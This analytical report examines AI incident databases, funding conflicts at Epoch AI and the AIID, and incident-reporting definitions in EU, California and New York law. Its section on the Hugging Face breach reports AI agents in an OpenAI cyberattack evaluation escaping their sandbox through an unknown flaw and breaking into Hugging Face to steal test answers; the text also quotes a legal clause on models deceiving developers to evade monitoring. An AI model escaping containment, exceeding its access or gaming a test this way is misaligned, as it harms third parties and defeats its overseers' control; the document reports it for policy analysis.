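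The AIID's share is much smaller. Open Philanthropy recommended a $100,000 grant to maintain the database, about as much as Epoch spent in an average week of 2025.

Epoch's main donor, Coefficient Giving, also uses its data. Luke Muehlhauser, who directs the funder's work on AI governance and policy, told Epoch that the forecasts guiding its grants often use numbers from Epoch's reports. The funder therefore has good reason to want accurate data, but Epoch could be in an awkward position if its data suggested that AI was advancing too slowly to justify so much spending on the subject. Nothing suggests that the funder has interfered, and Epoch says that full editorial independence is one of the things it looks for before accepting work.

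### The AIID looks for sponsors

The AIID's hosting costs jumped in December 2025, when traffic exceeded what its servers could handle for free. McGregor wrote in January 2026 that the site had transferred enough data in November for nearly 80,000 downloads of the complete database. McGregor wondered whether some of the visitors were AI agents.

The database had more than 400,000 active users in 2025, but its data is free, so each new user adds costs without adding income. McGregor didn't publish the hosting bill, which makes it hard to judge how serious the funding shortage is.

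McGregor hoped that philanthropies would pay for extensions to the database but didn't think their money was well suited to maintaining it, and invited readers to say if this was wrong. The post doesn't say why. The reason is probably that foundations prefer time-limited projects that produce something new, while a database needs editors and servers every year. The $100,000 grant for maintenance is an exception, although it wouldn't pay for many years of editing.

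The plan was to get money from the governance, risk and compliance industry, which helps other companies follow laws and manage risks. These firms already benefit from the database. Some of them buy advertisements that appear when people search Google for its web address, and McGregor suggested that they could sponsor it directly instead. The Responsible AI Collaborative offered a limited number of firms a one-year trial. In return for their money, sponsors would get:

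- direct input into the development of the database
- early and guaranteed access to incident data
- opportunities to use the partnership in their branding

A compliance firm's involvement is a potential problem because the firm sells more software when its customers are worried about AI, and some of those customers may appear in the database as the companies responsible for harm.

The first sponsor, Trustible, which sells AI governance software, tried to answer this concern in its announcement (Trustible, 2026). It said it would have no role in editorial decisions, including which incidents enter the database and how editors evaluate them. It gained permission to show AIID records in its product and to alert customers to new incidents involving the kinds of AI they use. The two organisations would also conduct and publish joint research.

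These promises are consistent with "direct input" if sponsors can influence the database's features but not its records. But features affect what researchers can find. If sponsors asked for better fields on vendors and industries, and nobody paid for better fields on victims, the database would gradually become more useful to companies than to the people AI had harmed. The AIID could reduce this risk by publishing its sponsorship contracts and a list of the features sponsors requested.

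*Matching Incidents to Use Cases* (Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton, 2026) describes a working tool that the partnership had produced by August 2026. Searching by product name works badly, because a popular model may have dozens of irrelevant incidents, while the most relevant one may involve a different model. Trustible therefore uses a language model to write a short statement of what each system in the AIID was meant to do, as its owner might have described it before the incident. It writes a similar statement for each of a customer's systems, turns the statements into embeddings and looks for close matches. A company that uses AI to suggest code could get a warning about another firm's coding tool that had reproduced unlicensed software.

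Kornilova and colleagues warn that finding no match doesn't mean there is no risk. They also say that Trustible didn't pay for the post and that the AIID doesn't accept paid articles. Still, Kornilova works for Trustible and the post describes the method its product uses, so the sponsor got useful publicity.

It's too early to say whether sponsorship will cover the AIID's costs. McGregor called the January post the first in a series on funding, but the database's blog had no second part by mid-August, and the August post mentions no sponsor other than Trustible. The trial year ends around January 2027.

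### OpenAI and FrontierMath

Epoch AI has faced a public dispute over OpenAI's support for FrontierMath, Epoch AI's test of very difficult mathematics problems, most of them unpublished. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved 25.2% of the problems, up from a previous record of 2.0%. Epoch had not yet publicly disclosed OpenAI's support. It did so in a footnote in the fifth update to its paper, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

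More than 60 mathematicians helped write the problems. In *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a contractor complained that most contributors had believed the questions and answers would stay private and only Epoch would run the test. Epoch replied that it had told only some of the mathematicians that an AI lab was paying, and that it hadn't named the lab. It called this a mistake and said it should have insisted on being open with contributors from the start. Its contract had prevented it from naming OpenAI until around the launch of o3.

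Besides providing funding, OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 FrontierMath questions, and it can see the questions and solutions for all but 50, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. Epoch said that OpenAI had agreed not to train models on them, but the agreement was only verbal.

One of critics' two complaints was that OpenAI might have trained o3 on the questions. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, personally thought the score was genuine, but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it before completing its own evaluation. When Epoch tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, it got about 10%. OpenAI's higher score came from a version that used much more computing power, so the difference doesn't establish whether OpenAI trained o3 on the questions.

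The other complaint was about secrecy, and it holds even if OpenAI never trained on the problems. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer objects that OpenAI secretly paid for the test and got privileged access in return. A company that can read the questions can find out what kinds of mathematics its model is bad at and look for training data on those subjects, while its competitors have to guess.

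OpenAI later also commissioned Tier 4, a harder set of 50 problems, and Epoch withheld 20 of them (40%) from the company, compared with 50 of 300 (17%) in the earlier set. But 20 questions are too few for a precise check. If a model solves a quarter of them, the margin of error is about 19 percentage points, compared with 12 for a set of 50.

Epoch now also publishes a list of its clients, except for some engagements worth less than $30,000. The list includes two more FrontierMath projects for OpenAI in 2026, one of them an audit of the test's data. Epoch has responded to the dispute by disclosing more while continuing to work for OpenAI. This is defensible, because good tests are expensive and AI companies are among the few organisations willing to pay for them. Results on the withheld questions still deserve more weight.

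#### Epoch's other commercial ties

The Epoch Capabilities Index has a similar connection. Google DeepMind commissioned the "Rosetta Stone" paper that introduced its method, and the index ranks Google's models against those of its competitors. Epoch says it launched the index independently. Because the method is public, Epoch would find it hard to favour Google unnoticed, but outsiders should watch which tests it adds or removes.

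Epoch also invests some of its money in AI and semiconductor stocks. It argues that any gains would give it more to spend in the scenarios where its work matters most. That makes sense as a financial strategy, but Epoch then profits when investors expect AI to grow, and its data helps form those expectations. Its clients include the investment firms Bridgewater Associates and Sequoia Capital Global Equities. Readers could better judge whether the investments matter if Epoch published its holdings, or at least the share of its funds they make up.

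### Conflicts without a sponsor

Companies that publish trackers may have an interest in the results even without sponsors. Gray Swan, for example, is a security startup, so its finding that many AI agents cheat is also good advertising for AI security. A testing company may also want to sell its services to the developers it ranks. Artificial Analysis and Gray Swan both keep some questions or scenarios secret, so the public can't check them for bias, but independent auditors could if they agreed to keep the material confidential.

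AIM has an unusual conflict of interest because OpenAI's models are used to classify news stories as incidents, including stories about OpenAI. There is no evidence that the models are biased towards OpenAI. The OECD could check for bias cheaply by using another company's model to classify a few hundred of the same stories and comparing the results for each developer.

Some curators also advise governments. McGregor has consulted for researchers and governments on six continents, and both he and Heather Frase, an AIID board member, belong to the OECD's network of experts on AI. Governments benefit from advice from people who have read thousands of incident reports, but there is a risk that curators will recommend policies that bring their own organisations work or influence. In June 2026, McGregor recommended that governments start by collecting security incidents, which doesn't fit that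 pattern very well because the AIID doesn't specialise in them.

A greater concern is how often the same people appear. McGregor advises the MIT AI Risk Initiative, and he, Mylius and Peter Slattery, another member of the MIT team, co-wrote *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, the paper that found so many duplicates in AIM. People connected with the AIID and the MIT tracker thus helped produce one of the main comparisons between the AIID and its largest competitor. The paper openly reports the AIID's gaps, and other researchers can repeat its searches, but an evaluation by people with no connection to either database would be more convincing.

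### When support ends

Papers with Code was a website that linked machine learning papers to their software and recorded the best scores on thousands of tests. Meta, which owned it, closed it in July 2025. Much of the data survived because the site had regularly released it as files under an open licence, and other people put copies on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. The copies preserve the old scores but aren't updated with new ones. Hugging Face also launched a page of trending papers.

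The CVE list of software flaws, one of the models for the AIID, came close to a similar interruption. The MITRE Corporation runs it under a contract with the US government. On 15 April 2025, MITRE warned the programme's board that the contract would expire the next day. The government's cybersecurity agency then extended it by 11 months. The existing records were in little danger because copies were available on GitHub, but a lapse could have stopped the programme from assigning identifiers to new flaws. Some board members responded by announcing a CVE Foundation, so that the programme would no longer depend on a single government.

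The AIID publishes dated snapshots and its code is open source, so another organisation could put the old records back online if the site shut down. Replacing Atherton, the lead editor, would be much harder. If Atherton left and nobody took over, the database would stay online but gain new records much more slowly.

This would also affect projects that rely on the AIID. MIT's tracker would have fewer incidents to classify, Trustible's customers would get fewer alerts, and Stanford's AI Index would have a lower yearly total. People who didn't know about the staffing problem could easily mistake the drop for a decline in AI harm. A second paid editor would be the best protection and would allow the kind of double-checking that medical reviewers do.

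AIM relies on Event Registry for its news and on OpenAI for its classifications, rather than on one editor. If OpenAI withdrew the models AIM uses, the OECD would have to choose replacements, and the trend could change again, as it did in November 2024. AIM's download limit would also make it harder for outsiders to save its records.

### Which funding suits a database

| Source of money | Example | Main threat to independence | Main threat to durability |
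|---|---|---|---|
| Grants | Epoch AI | The funder may have strong views about AI | Grants end, and the funder may change its priorities |
| Intergovernmental budget | AIM | Member governments may avoid embarrassing subjects | Members may cut the budget |
| Sponsorship | AIID since 2026 | Sponsors may want particular features or records | Sponsors can leave after a year |
| Paid access or commissioned work | Epoch's consultancy | Customers may be the companies under study | Customers may find another supplier |
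| Public contract | CVE | The government can set conditions | A single missed renewal can stop the work |

No funding source is best for both independence and durability. Grants usually leave curators free to publish what they find, if the funder doesn't sell AI, but an organisation that gets 96% of its listed donations from one source is vulnerable to losing it. An intergovernmental budget is probably the most durable, since the OECD has many members and AIM costs most of them little.

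Charging everyone for access to an incident database would be a poor choice, because journalists, students and people harmed by AI would lose access first, and some of them also submit reports. Charging only for heavy automated use would be fairer. The AIID could keep its website and snapshots free, put the snapshots on a free hosting site, and ask companies to pay for a fast, reliable data feed. This would address the traffic that raised its costs and make sponsors' early access less important.

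A public contract like CVE's could support several editors, but governments may be reluctant to offer one. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, argues that collecting reports of security flaws is politically easy because companies and the public both benefit. But injured people can use a record of harm to sue, so a government that paid for a database of harms would be helping to collect evidence against some of its most powerful companies. The risk of lawsuits also gives companies with good internal data a reason not to share it, since a court could order them to hand over whatever they had written down.

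## How curators' choices reach policy

A database can influence policy in three ways. Officials may cite it, which anyone can confirm by finding the citation. Lawmakers may borrow its definitions. Similar wording doesn't prove borrowing, because both texts may derive from an older one, so the evidence has to include dates, drafts or an acknowledgement. Finally, the database may change a decision. Showing this requires evidence that officials would have acted differently without the data, such as a draft they revised after seeing it.

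The OECD says AIM's goal is to provide "the evidence-base to inform related AI policy discussions". The texts of laws are better evidence than this stated goal of what curators have achieved, and so far those texts contain a lot of shared wording and very little data.

### The incident count

Stanford HAI's AI Index for 2026 reports 362 incidents for all of 2025, from the AIID, and 435 for January 2026 alone, from AIM. January was AIM's peak, but its six-month average of 326 a month would still come to about 3,900 a year, eleven times the AIID's total. The headline figure therefore depends far more on the choice of source than on anything that happened in 2025.

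The AI Index uses the AIID as its main source because of its "reliability and stable incident records". It adds that human editors produce higher-quality records, but that additions are slower and biased towards English-language media and highly visible incidents. The choice seems right for a yearly trend, since AIM changed its software in 2024. But if the Index had started with AIM, it would have reported thousands of incidents a year from an equally respectable source.

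The caveats start to disappear within the same chapter. Its opening highlights, where many readers stop, give the rise from 233 to 362 without the warning about English-language coverage or the footnote about changes to earlier years' totals. The main text presents AIM's figures as confirmation, saying that both databases show a "consistent and sharp increase". Both databases depend on the news, so their counts would also rise together if journalists wrote more about AI.

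For a survey in the same chapter, the AI Index and the consultancy McKinsey asked business leaders whether their organisations had experienced AI incidents, and 8% said yes in both 2024 and 2025. Among organisations with incidents, the share reporting three to five rose from 30% to 50%. The survey had no respondents from China and covers only what organisations notice and admit, so it can't replace the databases. Still, a legislator would think that nothing had changed or that harm had risen by more than half, depending on whether they saw only the survey's 8% or only the AIID's total.

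Incident counts are harder to find in official decisions. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) opens with sixteen findings that explain why the state needs a law on advanced AI. One is that incident reporting allows monitoring of AI's effects after release, but none includes an incident count.

Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the European Commission sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents, including how many there had been and where the EU was affected. Asking companies directly is sensible because a news database can't include incidents that a company has kept private. The EU's AI Office also briefed two advisory bodies in November on technological developments, and one of the briefings covered incidents. That briefing may have drawn on public databases, but confirming this would require seeing its sources.

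### Three legal and official definitions

The OECD's definition of an AI incident closely resembles the definition of a "serious incident" in the EU's AI Act. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, say that they based the OECD's wording partly on the definition then proposed for the Act.

Database curators helped write the OECD's version. Marko Grobelnik, who helped develop AIM, co-chaired the expert group with officials from the European Commission, the US standards agency and the White House. Kevin Paeth, who later led the AIID's study of difficult cases, did the initial research and drafting, and Sean McGregor and Heather Frase of the AIID gave feedback. The curators were therefore adapting a legal text for wider use alongside some of the officials who would have to apply such texts.

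The OECD's work has since had some influence in the other direction. When the European Commission published draft guidance on reporting serious incidents, it said that the guidance's approach "seeks alignment" with AIM and the OECD's common reporting framework. In that statement, the Commission didn't identify any part of the guidance that changed because of the OECD's work.

Perset and Aranda also explain how to apply the OECD's definition. Psychological harm counts as harm to health, and financial loss counts as harm to property. Training a model on proprietary information can be an incident before anyone uses the model, because it may infringe copyright. "AI-related risks" count as hazards if they could lead to incidents, which helps explain why AIM includes warnings about the future.

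The EU's definition is narrower, and California's is narrower still. The EU column below uses the final text as quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2025).

| | OECD: "AI incident" | EU: "serious incident" | California: "critical safety incident" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to people | Any injury or harm to health | Death or serious harm to health | Death or bodily injury after theft of a model or loss of control; otherwise more than 50 people killed or seriously injured |
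| Harm to property | Any, including financial loss | Serious harm | More than $1 billion from a single incident |
| Harm to rights | Violations of human rights, or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights | Breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights | Not included |
| Harm must have occurred | Yes | Yes | Yes, except for one kind of deception by a model |
| Systems covered | Any AI system | The reporting duties cover high-risk systems and the most capable general-purpose models | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations |

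DLA Piper notes that the EU leaves many of its terms vague or undefined, and that industry has criticised this. The part about fundamental rights also omits the word "serious", so a minor breach could qualify, while minor damage to property couldn't. The OECD's separate definition of a "serious AI incident" applies the word to all four types of harm.

SB 53 takes nothing recognisable from the OECD. It defines a critical safety incident as any of the following:

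- someone gains unauthorised access to the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), or changes or copies them, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, causes actual harm
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk

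The same law has a wider definition for protecting whistleblowers. Under that definition, theft of a model's weights also counts if it damages property, and the model can be of any size. An analysis for the California State Assembly lists some exclusions from catastrophic risk, including stock market losses and information that was already publicly available in a similar form.

Other US states have copied California's definition of a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both define the term the same way, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). California's choices have therefore influenced US incident law more directly than those of any database.

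These definitions can treat the same death very differently. If a user died by suicide after a chatbot encouraged it, the AIID and AIM would both record an incident. In the EU, the company might have to report the death if it made one of the most capable models. In California, it would apparently have no duty to report, because nobody stole the model or lost control of it, and a single death is well below the threshold for catastrophe.

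#### The Hugging Face breach

An incident during an OpenAI evaluation tested the laws in July 2026. OpenAI was measuring how well agents built on two of its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had switched off the filters that normally block such behaviour and confined the agents to an environment without internet access. The agents escaped through a previously unknown software flaw, then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, to get the answers to the test.

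Arnold and Llerena conclude that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report this under the state laws. Nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited, so only the clause about deception could apply. The agents bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and used stolen answers, but they may simply have tried every available way to complete the task, without hiding anything. OpenAI had designed the test to elicit hacking, though not an attack on a real company. The event must also demonstrate a materially increased risk of catastrophe, which is the hardest condition to meet because breaking in to get test answers is very different from causing mass injury.

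Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that the incident was reportable under the Act, but that future ones may not be. OpenAI disclosed the incident to both the AI Office and the public.

By contrast, the incident easily fits the AIID's criteria because it was a specific event, caused by an AI system, that harmed an identifiable company. Public databases can record such an event within days, regardless of what lawyers eventually decide about the word "deception".

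### Compute thresholds

Some AI laws apply only to models above a certain level of training compute. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its strictest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

If training compute at the frontier keeps growing fivefold a year, the leading developers will take about 17 months to get from the EU's compute threshold to California's. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would be presumed risky under the EU's threshold but is below California's.

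Epoch AI has the best-known public data on training compute, but neither the AI Act nor SB 53 mentions it. California's threshold in SB 53, 10²⁶ operations, has a more obvious precedent. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI used the same number, though President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The origin of New York's thresholds is even clearer, because the law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) that lawmakers added the compute and revenue thresholds when they amended the act, and that both match California's.

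The laws alone don't show that Epoch set the thresholds. Legislative staff could have used Epoch's charts to check how many models a threshold would cover, but confirming that would take a memo, a committee report or an interview with someone who was there.

#### Reviewing the thresholds

Epoch's data is more likely to matter when governments revise the numbers. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition of a frontier model so that it still covers models at the frontier. The department must also consider how easily developers can tell in advance whether the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify this. The law doesn't specify which data the department should use.

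The European Commission can change the EU's threshold without a new act of parliament. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment to the AI Act, keeps this power in place for five years from August 2024, with automatic extensions unless the European Parliament or the member states object.

A database of training compute can show reviewers whether a fixed threshold still separates the leading models from ordinary ones. It is much less useful for deciding whether a particular model is above the threshold. For example, the range around Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 includes both legal thresholds.

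The uncertainty affects whether even the largest known model clearly exceeds California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch puts Grok 4 at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If that estimate were labeled "likely", meaning correct within a factor of ten, the true value could be as low as 5 × 10²⁵, half the threshold. Only an estimate labeled "confident" could put a model of that size clearly above the threshold.

The definitions of compute don't quite match either. SB 53 counts the compute used for the original training run and for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes to the model. An estimate based on the number of tokens in the original run would leave out those changes, so a model could fall below the threshold by that estimate but above it by the developer's own records.

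Regulators therefore have to rely on what developers declare. In an open letter to EU leaders, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers asked the EU to build the capacity to verify these declarations, according to Uuk. Public estimates could help by showing which declarations look implausible. For example, a company that declared 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model that Epoch confidently estimated at 6 × 10²⁵ would need to explain the difference.

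### What companies must report and what the public can read

Public incident databases are still needed even though some governments now require companies to report incidents. The requirements cover a small fraction of AI systems, and the reports mostly stay with the government.

One of the EU's two incident-reporting duties applies to companies that provide general-purpose models with systemic risk. They must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. The 2026 amendment doesn't postpone this duty.

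The other duty covers high-risk AI systems, such as those used to screen job applicants or assess borrowers. The Commission had planned for this duty to start in August 2026. The amendment delays the rules for classifying systems as high-risk to 2 December 2027 for most uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until those rules take effect, the duty will apply to few systems, if any.

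Under the amendment, the Act covers high-risk systems already on the market before those dates only if their design later changes significantly, though public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030 in any case. A private lender that bought a credit-scoring model in 2026 and never significantly changed its design might never have to report that the model treated applicants unfairly. Such unfair treatment is also one of the harms journalists are least likely to notice, so it could be missing from both the official reports and the public databases.

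| Duty | Applies from | Deadline | What must be made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models with systemic risk | August 2025 | Without undue delay | No duty to publish reports |
| EU, high-risk systems | In practice, December 2027 or August 2028 | Depends on the harm | No duty to publish reports |
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027, sent to the legislature and governor |
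| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Anonymised yearly summary from 2028, sent to the legislature and governor |

New York's shorter deadline of 72 hours starts when a developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a company can't wait until it has finished investigating. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports and can write further rules, including on what companies must disclose after an incident. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

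California's reporting form has to cover only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally. Members of the public can submit reports too, but the state has to review only those from developers. It doesn't have to release any of them, because SB 53 exempts them from the state's public records law.

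There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. California's legislature argues that the reports may contain information that could threaten public safety or interfere with the response to an incident. A report describing an unrepaired flaw would help the next attacker. Companies may also be more honest if a report is less likely to be used in a lawsuit.

Outsiders learn almost nothing from a yearly summary without names. If California's first summary lists no critical safety incidents, there may have been none, or companies may have decided that theirs didn't qualify. To help tell which, a reader could search the AIID's records for events that seem to meet the legal definition and ask why nobody reported them.

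The secrecy also prevents researchers from using official reports to estimate how many incidents the databases miss. The reports could supply the independent list that capture–recapture needs, but nobody can match an anonymous total to individual records. Governments could fix much of this by stating how many of the reported incidents were already public and giving their AIID numbers, which would reveal nothing new about any company.

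Most AI harm falls outside these laws. In May 2026, *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* found that no jurisdiction beyond the EU, California and New York required AI-specific incident reports or encouraged voluntary ones. Illinois has since joined them, but the state laws cover only a few developers. Those state laws would not cover a deepfake scam run with free software, an invented citation in a court filing or the Air Canada chatbot's bad advice. The paper also notes that EU reports go to different authorities and that no one is required to combine them. For now, anyone comparing harms across companies and countries has to use the public databases.

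### Whether to wait for evidence

The question of how much evidence a government should have before it regulates AI matters to curators because opponents of a law can cite a lack of entries in a database as easily as supporters can cite the entries it has.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) accept that evidence is essential, but argue that demanding a very high standard of it leads governments to neglect some risks systematically. Companies can choose what to disclose, and researchers find it easier to study harms that are familiar and easy to measure. The paper also notes that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries called for more evidence to delay regulation. It proposes starting with rules that produce evidence, such as requirements to register models, assess their risks and report incidents.

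In *Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Bommasani and colleagues are more optimistic about the phrase "evidence-based". They want lawmakers to base AI policy on scientific evidence and to use policy to generate more of it. Their proposals include testing models before release, making companies disclose more, monitoring harm after release and protecting outside researchers from legal threats.

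The two papers recommend similar steps, so they disagree less than their titles suggest. They differ on what governments should do while the evidence is still missing. Bommasani and colleagues worry more about speculative policies, which could burden useful technology without making anyone safer. Casper and colleagues worry more that governments will keep waiting indefinitely, because the companies that benefit from delay also hold much of the evidence.

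A database of past harm is weakest on exactly the risks that divide them. Suppose that a certain kind of AI catastrophe had a 39% chance of happening each year. There would still be about a 5% chance of getting through six years without one:

(1 − 0.39)⁶ ≈ 0.05

Six years of records without a catastrophe can rule out, at the usual 95% confidence level, only a yearly risk above about 39%. Even that assumes a constant risk, which is doubtful when models improve so quickly. For common harms such as fraud, by contrast, lawmakers can learn a good deal from a few months of records about who gets hurt and how.

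How much evidence a rule should need depends on how burdensome it would be if it proved unnecessary. A short incident report is almost no burden for a large company, so a plausible risk is enough to justify asking for one. Banning a product or halting a training run is much more burdensome and needs a stronger case, although some risks could be bad enough to justify it before anyone has been harmed. Arnold and Llerena similarly suggest that reporting laws can apply light duties to a wide range of events and heavier duties to a narrower range.

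California's SB 53 is the clearest attempt to put evidence-generating policy into law. After vetoing a stricter bill in 2024, the state's governor convened a group of experts. Bommasani was one of the lead writers of their report, which recommended incident reporting, transparency and whistleblower protections. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* describes SB 53 as an attempt to codify those recommendations. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* presents the law as a way to build the evidence base for future regulation.

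The law's definition of an incident works against that purpose, because companies mostly don't have to report until someone has died or been injured. By then, as Arnold and Llerena point out, the government and the public would probably know anyway. They recommend requiring reports of model theft and loss of control even when nobody is hurt, and of anything unexpected that would change the government's understanding of the risks. *Pitfalls* lead author Stephen Casper asked several questions about the Hugging Face breach that such reports could answer, including how hard the test environment was to escape and what instructions the agents had received. News databases can record the breach, but only OpenAI has the logs with these details.
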